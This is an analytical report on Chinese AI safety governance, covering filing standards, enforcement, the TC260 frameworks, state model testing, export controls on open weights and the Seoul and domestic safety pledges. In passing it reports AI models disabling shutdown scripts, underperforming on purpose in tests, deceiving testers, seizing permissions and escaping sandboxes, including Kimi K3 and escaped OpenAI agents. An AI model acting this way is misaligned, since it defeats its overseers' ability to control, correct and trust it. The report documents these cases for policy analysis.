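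The list also omits most catastrophic risks. A lab could include many questions about nerve agents under the promotion of terrorism or harm to someone's health, but it is not required to include any. Loss of control fits the list less well, because it concerns what a system does and the test measures what a model writes. The DeepSeek model in Concordia AI's shutdown test misbehaved often, but two thousand questions about values, discrimination and copyright would not have revealed this.

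The 2024 version told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, and this passage was in chapter 4, so a lab could ignore it and still report full compliance. The 2025 standard, which now supports filing, omits the passage. TC260 may have thought the subject belonged in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance.

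### Labels and companions

Regulators have added duties for particular kinds of output and service since they first set launch requirements for chatbots. The Interim Measures already required labels on generated images and video, under rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023. Separate labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, extend labelling to text and audio and require both visible labels for users and hidden ones in file metadata. DeepSeek says it puts warnings on its welcome page, after generated text and at the bottom of the chat window. Labels help against fraud and fake news, but they don't stop a user who wants the model's help with a cyberattack and doesn't plan to publish the answer.

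The rules on human-like companions address something closer to a risk that safety researchers study. Five agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) notes that customer service, question answering and work assistants without such interaction are exempt, so the rules don't cover the Hangzhou chatbot unless the lab gives it a personality and encourages users to confide in it.

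*今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026) describes seven activities banned for labs that offer human-like AI services. Labs may not, for example, offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence, or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. They must submit an assessment report to the provincial cyberspace office in certain cases, including when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must also remind users that they are talking to a machine, and do so more prominently when a user shows signs of dependence.

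DeepSeek's December policy also covers harmful manipulation, so the binding rule partly overlaps with the lab's own list of dangers. But the rule deals with lonely or young users who become attached to an AI companion, which is a different problem from a model deceiving its developers or swaying an election. The rule's practical reach is also small so far. The CAC counted only one companion service among the 133 filings of September and October 2026.

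A measure of 20 March 2026 may cover research that the Interim Measures exempt, because it applies to AI activities and not only to public services. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and conduct reviews, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an outside expert review. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* points out that earlier rules gave limited guidance on ethics or autonomous agents. The committees' influence will depend on whether they ever stop a project and whether anyone outside the company learns of it.

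### Refusals, delays and enforcement

The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass, but its November notice doesn't give the number of rejections or the waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether filing has ever delayed a frontier model. According to CoinCentral's summary of the *Science* paper, rejected applicants often receive little explanation. This evidence is second-hand, but the complaint came from researchers at two companies that have to use the system, and they published it under their own names.

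More is public about enforcement against services that skip the procedure or break the rules later. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, and its first targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the two registers at the end of October. The total includes other offenders as well as unfiled products, but it suggests that many small developers launch before filing and wait to see whether anyone notices. App stores now enforce some of the rules too. Huawei's store, for example, added a check for filing and labels.

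Officials also took down nine open-source datasets during this phase. Evidently they can act against freely downloadable material whose contents they object to, even though the Interim Measures are about services. The announcement doesn't mention removing any model weights.

In the second phase, the CAC turned to what people were making with AI. 新华网 reported on 2 September in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) that officials had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The published cases include absurd remakes of *Journey to the West*, fake disaster footage, celebrity impersonations, disturbing cartoons for children, and chatbot characters with pornographic profiles. Companies that refused to correct problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. None of the published cases involves a weapon, a serious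 cyberattack or a system that escaped its operator's control.

Neither announcement lists DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba or Moonshot as an offender. In the July one, the regulator praises three of them for better controls: Alibaba for matching and blocking illegal content, Zhipu for catching users who change their purpose over several turns of conversation, and DeepSeek for screening out manipulated training data. It also credits MiniMax with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. The regulator is presenting these companies as examples and gives no test results. Its praise of MiniMax shows that officials consider preventing malware part of a provider's responsibilities, even though the standard has no questions about it.

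### What the rules compel

The law requires the Hangzhou lab to test the model before launch, filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users type, employ people to watch the service and suspend users who persistently enter forbidden material. A lab could reuse much of this against catastrophic misuse. Once it has classifiers on every incoming message and a procedure for closing accounts, adding a category for biological weapons takes far less work than building the system from scratch. In that limited sense, rules about political content may have made Chinese labs better prepared for other dangers than their leaders' speeches suggest.

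The lab still decides whether to add that category, whether to measure what the model could do for an attacker, whether to let independent researchers do so, and whether to publish the findings. The standard's transparency rules require a summary of the models and algorithms, the service's limitations and its use of personal data, so a lab can comply fully with them without telling outsiders anything about dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's public account of its models covers the required subjects. It also mentions safety assessments and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately attack the model, but gives no results for either.

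The widest gap in these rules is that neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a lab to delay or withhold weights because a model has become too capable, though the CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. The rules did not require Zhipu to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, so either the company chose to do so or officials asked it to through some other channel.

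## How the Chinese state addresses catastrophic risk and open-weight release

Since 2024, Chinese officials have written about the risk of AI escaping human control, mostly in nonbinding guidance. State institutes test models for some kinds of misuse. In November 2026, the government promised to speed up AI legislation. Officials did little about model weights until October 2026, when two ministries proposed export controls on AI technologies and told companies to start registering certain overseas transfers.

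### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The main guidance is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and its two successors. TC260, which also wrote the chatbot test, released the first version at a CAC cybersecurity forum on 9 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At that point TC260 treated loss of control as a future scenario, saying it could not rule out that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

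Version 2.0, in September 2025, added that a sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0 might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. So far it has been a poor guide to the binding tests, since the national standard for chatbots, which took effect two months later, has no questions on loss of control. In September 2025, TC260 published emergency response guidelines with a scheme for classifying and grading AI incidents, but AI Safety in China noted that they did not explicitly address the risks of frontier models.

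TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that models have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating pace. It asks whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of this process.

Version 3.0 also treats some loss-of-control behaviour as a defect of existing models. Alongside hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), TC260 lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box of examples drawn from industry reports describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, did badly on purpose after noticing a test, and broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no companies,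 but Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute a month earlier, so the problem was no longer confined to American models.

TC260 recommends grading a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and then matching the safeguards to the grade. Under this approach, unlike under the filing rules, a very capable programming agent with a few hundred users could rank above a weak chatbot with millions, though a high grade has no legal consequence.

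A nine-page appendix covers risk management for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the main text, an agent can go wrong by having too many permissions, misreading its instructions, using a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or acting on a corrupted memory. TC260 also warns that an agent might decide by itself to attack another system to achieve a legitimate goal. The CAC and other agencies had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour, and the user keeps the final decision.

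The passage on open weights is brief and even-handed. TC260 points out that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also objects that the makers of closed models set the safety rules alone and that outsiders cannot easily audit those rules.

The framework is guidance, so a lab that ignored all of it would not be breaking the law. It describes innovation as the "first priority", and on catastrophic risks it commits only to studying principles on which countries might agree. The framework's influence depends on whether TC260 later covers these risks in standards that regulators enforce, and on whether companies voluntarily adopt the framework's vocabulary.

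### What state institutes test

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, has run safety tests since April 2024 and recruits companies for them through the AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the December 2024 pledge. In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It graded one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeff Ding.

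CAICT anonymised most of the results, so a customer cannot tell which two models it considered high-risk. But it rated only four models below medium risk, so it must have rated at least five of Alibaba's nine models and at least two of the six from DeepSeek and Zhipu as medium or high risk.

AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank, almost certainly CAICT, had tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, a danger the chatbot standard leaves out. State researchers therefore knew about this weakness roughly a year before Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. But CAICT is not a regulator, and a poor result does not keep a model off the market. The results are also anonymous, which removes most of the commercial pressure a poor one would create.

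CAICT's other tests cover more than one meaning of *anquan*. With Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering, and found sensitive categories of content in 6% of cases. It also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to elicit it. The first finding probably matters most to censors, while the second could be relevant to weapons or malware, depending on what the testers asked for.

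CAICT invited companies to register for a new 2026 round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme includes coding models, automated tests of agents, AI smartphones and a measure of how independently AI can write code. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad grade can stay away. The certificates give other companies a reason to take part, and probably also give CAICT a reason to keep embarrassing results anonymous.

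Another institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help it build a national safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the chatbot standard, so the planners have probably used the standard's list. If they have, the benchmark will omit most catastrophic risks too. It could still improve on the standard, since the institute plans to include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

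None of this amounts to compulsory testing for dangerous abilities. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose advice helped shape Chinese AI rules, China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting problems to the government promptly. This weakens the substitution claim, because on the risks that matter most here, the system Zhang describes relies on the conscience of people inside the labs.

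### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test frontier models. China's counterpart is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the network's main job was to represent China in international discussions and that it showed few signs of testing models itself.

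The people involved in the association take catastrophic risk seriously. Its leading members include Andrew Yao, who signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Some member institutions run their own relevant tests, such as whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. But the association has no power over labs, and its relationship with the government is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

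Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mostly to get a seat in international talks. They also argue that the association could change policy indirectly by giving scientists who worry about catastrophe more standing with officials. They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 would be an early test of how far top leaders would engage. Xi Jinping gave a clearer sign of engagement a year later, when he attended the conference for the first time and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

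Officials have repeated that phrase since. TC260 put it into version 3.0 in September, the commerce ministry used it to justify export controls in October, and it appeared in China's account of Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in November. The repetition shows that the idea has authority, but it is weaker evidence that these officials are concerned, because Chinese ministries routinely apply the leader's wording to plans they already had.

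### Legislation, Qiushi and talks with Washington

China has no general AI law. In October 2025 its legislature added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged the change mainly a signal of the government's priorities, because it placed no new duties on developers and did not address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The newsletter also saw the change as part of a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws.

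That strategy may be changing. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt, but they could also repeat the current list of 31 risks at more stages. Beijing has postponed a comprehensive AI law before, over worries about falling behind the United States, so the announcement is best treated as a statement of intent until there is a text.

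The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay created no duty to test for loss of control.

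Talks with the United States have also produced more agreement on principles than on measures. A Fudan University analysis (2026) credited Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. After a second summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

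The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel could help if a model escaped or an attack spread across borders, but nothing made public so far requires a lab in either country to change how it trains or releases a model.

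### The export-control proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also introduced a registration requirement that took effect immediately and lasts until the revised list comes into force.

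The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Among the AI items, they would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

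The important question for the labs is what counts as an export. In an answer published by 第一财经, the ministry said this depends on whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model's technology |
| A lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not an export of the model's technology |
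| Restricted technology deployed on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Restricted technology deployed on other servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

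A company in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to DeepSeek's servers in China, and that would not count as an export. DeepSeek would need a licence to install a restricted model in that company's data centre, but if it published the same model's weights for everyone, it would qualify for the automatic route, under which the ministry promises approval almost as soon as a company applies.

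Under the simpler temporary registration rule, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign control. The company mainly has to state the technology's sender, recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. From these details the ministry would learn a good deal about the trade in Chinese AI, but it could not tell whether a model can help to build a weapon.

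DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) described this as an approval and noted that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. "Approval" probably overstates it, because the notice calls for companies to submit information and does not describe any review of the model. Six days was enough for both companies to register. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro while the rule was in force, so registration did not stop the release of strong open models.

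### Safety, economic advantage or control

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. On 16 October, its spokesperson warned journalists that criminals or other hostile groups could use self-directed malware to attack critical infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. The spokesperson also spoke of preventing AI from spreading improperly or getting out of control. This reason fits the items on malicious code and vulnerabilities well, because they describe dangerous abilities.

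Safety concerns explain the rest of the proposal less well. The ministries included solar cells in the same package, and these pose no risk of escaping human control. The treatment of open weights is also odd for a safety measure. Publishing a model makes it available to any criminal with enough computing power, yet publication qualifies for an automatic licence, while a sale to one identified foreign customer can require a full one. Export controls also do not address misuse within China, where a hacker may be as dangerous as one abroad.

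Economic advantage explains more of the package. Analysts quoted by the Global Times said that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it, and needs to keep core technologies from leaving the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) likewise linked the proposal to competition with Washington. But Beijing still makes it easy to give trade secrets away, so protecting them cannot be its only aim. It has other reasons to favour open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* describes the goodwill they earn abroad, the business they may bring to Chinese cloud companies, and the pressure they put on expensive American rivals. They also support China's diplomacy in developing countries. In July, 29 countries signed up as founding members of a Shanghai-based organisation meant to narrow the AI gap for poorer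 nations, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*.

A desire to keep control by leaving options open best explains the whole design. Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. The earlier negotiations support this reading. Officials had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu behind closed doors since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options they discussed ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October proposal is close to the mild end of that range, and the ministries can tighten the rules later by withdrawing the automatic licence.

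A ban on exporting a model's weights would matter for catastrophic risk whatever its motive. Anyone abroad can download a published file, so the ban would in practice also prohibit publishing the weights. Liang could then keep his promise to release even his strongest model only if the commerce ministry allowed it. The existing ban on exporting malicious-code technology might already have this effect on some models, if officials applied it to general-purpose models that are good at writing malware. Its label, "AI-driven malicious code generation", could cover such models, but officials could equally limit it to purpose-built hacking tools.

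### How serious the state is

Those who think Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk can point to how official discussion of loss of control has changed. It was treated as a hypothetical in 2024 and as a list of reported incidents in 2026, and the subject moved from a technical committee to Xi and Qiushi. On 13 September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. But his concern was what foreign models might do to China, and a government with that concern may want stronger Chinese models sooner. Open-weight models can also seem useful for defence. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

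Sceptics can point out that the think tank that tested the coding models acknowledged loss of control in its 2025 report but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers can believe this and still be sincerely concerned, but the belief makes a pause or a ban on open weights seem unnecessary.

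A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* took a position between these two views, saying that, at least before Mythos, safety had risen much higher on the agenda but the government had not made up its mind. This fits the record better than either of the more confident views. Officials have described catastrophic risks in increasing detail for two years but have not yet required a lab to measure one. A discussion on the Sinica Podcast suggests that the decision is hard because the state wants competitive models, protection from cyberattacks and models it can control, and a rule that helps with one of these can hurt another.

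The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy attributes such indecision to a longer cycle, in which China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong. They promoted AI with little regulation from 2017 to early 2020. Then, confident in Chinese facial recognition and with the economy recovering, they cracked down on technology companies, stopping Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and fining Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. They relaxed control again after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed them that China had fallen behind and economic growth dropped to about 3% that year.

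DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored Chinese leaders' confidence, but the economy stayed weak, so the two forces in Carnegie's account pulled in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. The events of autumn 2026 look like a cautious return to control that still protects growth. The state has new powers over exports, but open models receive licences automatically. The promise of faster legislation came from the agency responsible for economic planning.

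The cycle Carnegie describes concerns political and economic control, and past swings towards tighter control had little to do with catastrophic risk. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, for example, regulators required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy". Another swing could bring tighter censorship and fewer exports while tests for dangerous abilities remain voluntary, as they were when CAICT graded its 15 models.

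## The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Chinese regulators do not require tests for catastrophic risks, so a lab's own promises could matter more. Zhipu and two smaller Chinese labs signed the Seoul commitments, an international pledge from May 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic pledge that December. Only the Seoul signatories promised to stop work on a model if they could not control its risks. They also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but ten months later there was little sign that any of the three Chinese signatories had done so.

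### What the Seoul signatories promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Zhipu, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

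In its framework, a company has to set thresholds in advance for how much severe risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It checks how close each model comes to the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to reduce the risk, and it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't.

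Suppose a lab's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and specialists find that its new model can do this. The lab might train the model to refuse and add filters to its hosted service. But if it planned to publish the weights, it could not rely on the filters, and it would have to expect some users to train the refusals away. The promise to stop therefore restricts open-weight labs more than labs that only sell access, though Meta and Mistral, which have both published weights, signed the commitments.

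These promises go further than China's filing rules, which don't cover what a lab does with a model before offering it to the public, but nobody enforces them. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. Signatories should also consult their home governments on thresholds "as appropriate", so Zhipu's thresholds could reflect Beijing's priorities.

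### The Chinese signatories

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. The UK government highlighted that signature, announcing that leading companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models with unmanageable risks.

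Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page for the commitments. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese labs MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not join. The four new signatories had almost no time to meet the deadline, because the Paris summit began three days after they joined. By December 2025, Nvidia and Magic had published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

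That comparison comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American organisation that evaluates AI models. In December 2025 METR also listed Zhipu as having published no framework. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) had already concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

One source gives a different account of Zhipu. In a table from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the call to ban superintelligence, described Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. Yet a month later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", including its risk areas, safeguards and decision-making. Zhipu had answered the institute's survey, and the table's entry probably repeats its answer. Most likely, Zhipu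 had an internal framework and had made only parts of it public. The institute credited Zhipu with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, which partly fulfils the Seoul promises on external scrutiny.

Companies outside China had a better but mixed record. Of those 17 signatories, 12 had published a full framework by December 2025. France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. If the eight companies without a full framework had been picked at random from the 20 signatories, all three Chinese companies would have been among them about 5% of the time. The gap is probably not just chance, but it may have as much to do with money and staff as with nationality, since Mistral and Inflection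 are also much smaller than Google or Microsoft.

A published framework can still be vague. The institute's reviewers thought that Meta had set the trigger for its safeguards too high and left it unclear who would make the decision. xAI set numerical thresholds but did not specify what it would do if a model crossed one. Even Anthropic, which received the highest marks, relied on loosely defined criteria. On its framework, Zhipu scored lower than all five American companies in the index but higher than DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both failed.

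Some signatories have since changed their terms. The largest AI companies weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which summarised the institute's July 2026 index. The Seoul commitments allow a company to revise its approach if it explains why, so a weaker framework does not necessarily break the pledge. But the pledge constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite its thresholds as a model approaches them.

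In August 2026 Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further safety evaluation, which is roughly what the Seoul commitments describe. But because Zhipu had not published a framework, outsiders could not check whether the model had crossed a threshold or whether the company had reduced the risk enough to justify the release.

### The Industry Alliance's version

CAICT drafted the domestic pledge, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), and issued it in December 2024 through the China AI Industry Alliance. The first 17 signatories also included Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business. MiniMax and 01.AI signed as well, so all three Chinese companies on the Seoul list have made both sets of promises. Moonshot was not among the 17.

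| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external tests for "severe and novel threats" | Tests by dedicated experts before each release or update, with priority for general abilities and for uses such as medicine, finance and law |
| Transparency | A public framework by February 2025, and public reports on abilities, limitations and suitable uses | Public information on safety measures, abilities, limitations and potential risks, with no deadline |
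| Organisation | Clear roles and responsibilities, with sufficient resources | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Thresholds | A level of severe risk that the company would not tolerate, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Promise to stop | Yes, for development as well as release | None |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases |

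The two pledges are closest on transparency. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, and Alliance signatories promise information on its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". The Chinese pledge is slightly more specific on organisation, because it is easier for an outsider to ask a company to name its safety leader than to judge whether its resources are "sufficient". The Chinese pledge also explicitly requires tests before updates, which is useful for models that change every few weeks.

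The two sets of commitments differ most on thresholds. A Seoul threshold limits how dangerous a model may become, whereas an Alliance baseline is a standard that the company chooses to suit its needs, and the pledge does not require it to concern severe harm. A lab could adopt the pass mark from the national chatbot test as its baseline and keep the pledge without testing whether its model could help with a weapon. The pledge's signatories do not say what they would do if a model fell short, let alone promise to abandon it.

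The Seoul text deals with keeping unreleased weights secure. Only the Chinese pledge mentions open-source releases, which is an advantage because many of its signatories publish weights. But the signatories do not define "appropriate" measures. One lab could hold back a model with dangerous skills, another could release a similar one after some refusal training, and both could reasonably say that they had complied.

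### Later versions and compliance

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the Alliance pledge, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026). They described 43 practices, including safety team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. The pledge contains six commitments, and the companies described an average of about 2.4 practices each. By January 2026, the number of signatories had grown to 22.

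CAICT drafted the pledge, and it thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help with the report, so it is not an independent judge of how well the companies have done. Its account also shows that nobody had checked the disclosures systematically, and it suggests that the industry could use outside tests in future to verify them. Neither pledge explicitly requires the companies to publish safety results for particular models, and they have been slow to do so. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a China Economic Review report, gives figures for nine Chinese developers, seven of which were among the Alliance's first signatories.

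In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network launched alongside the Paris summit, issued a revised version of the pledge. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds commitments to cooperate internationally and to assess and prevent misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". The commitment on misuse brings the pledge closer to the Seoul commitments on weapons and cyberattacks, although the text mentions neither.

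In the 2024 version, signatories promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, the nearest the pledge came to loss of control. The 2025 revision omits that phrase and still has no thresholds, even though the association's founding document called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, as Elmgren and colleagues noted. The people who run the association evidently knew about the idea, but they either chose not to ask companies for thresholds or could not get them to agree.

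Elmgren and colleagues called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented on their article that the new text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had just reported on its progress under the first pledge. The text supports the first point, since it presents the association's members as the initiators and lists no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

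### Convergence or a different idea of safety?

Singer, writing a month after the Alliance pledge, argued that Chinese and Western developers were converging on the need for safeguards. He thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text, and the similar wording on transparency makes this likely. He also suggested that more Chinese companies might sign the Seoul commitments in time for the Paris summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed ten days later. Singer had also hoped that new signatories would publish frameworks, but they did not.

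Singer overstated the similarity on one important point when he said that companies in both groups promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. The Seoul signatories did, but the Alliance signatories promised to test for safety and reliability, with an emphasis on ordinary commercial uses. The Chinese promise would clearly cover testing whether a bank's chatbot gives bad loan advice. It might also cover testing whether a model can design a pathogen, but each company could decide whether to run that test.

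Singer acknowledged that the Chinese pledge lacks the red lines at the centre of the Seoul commitments. He suggested that Beijing might have seen red lines as too restrictive when it was trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown. This is plausible, but the missing promises are the ones that could force a company to give up a product.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project drew the opposite conclusion from the same pledge. In his view, shared words such as "red-teaming" conceal an idea of safety that puts the Party's political security first. He supported this by testing three Chinese models. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu's model denied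 that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". Colville reached the DeepSeek model through a third-party provider, so its answer probably came from its training rather than a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

These answers show that political rules shape the models, but not whether the same companies also test for biological weapons. The pledge does not mention socialist values, national unity or subversion. Colville's inference rests on the chatbot standard, but the version in force when the companies signed also included warnings about deceptive AI and weapons, though no tests for them. TC260 has since given loss of control more attention in its guidance.

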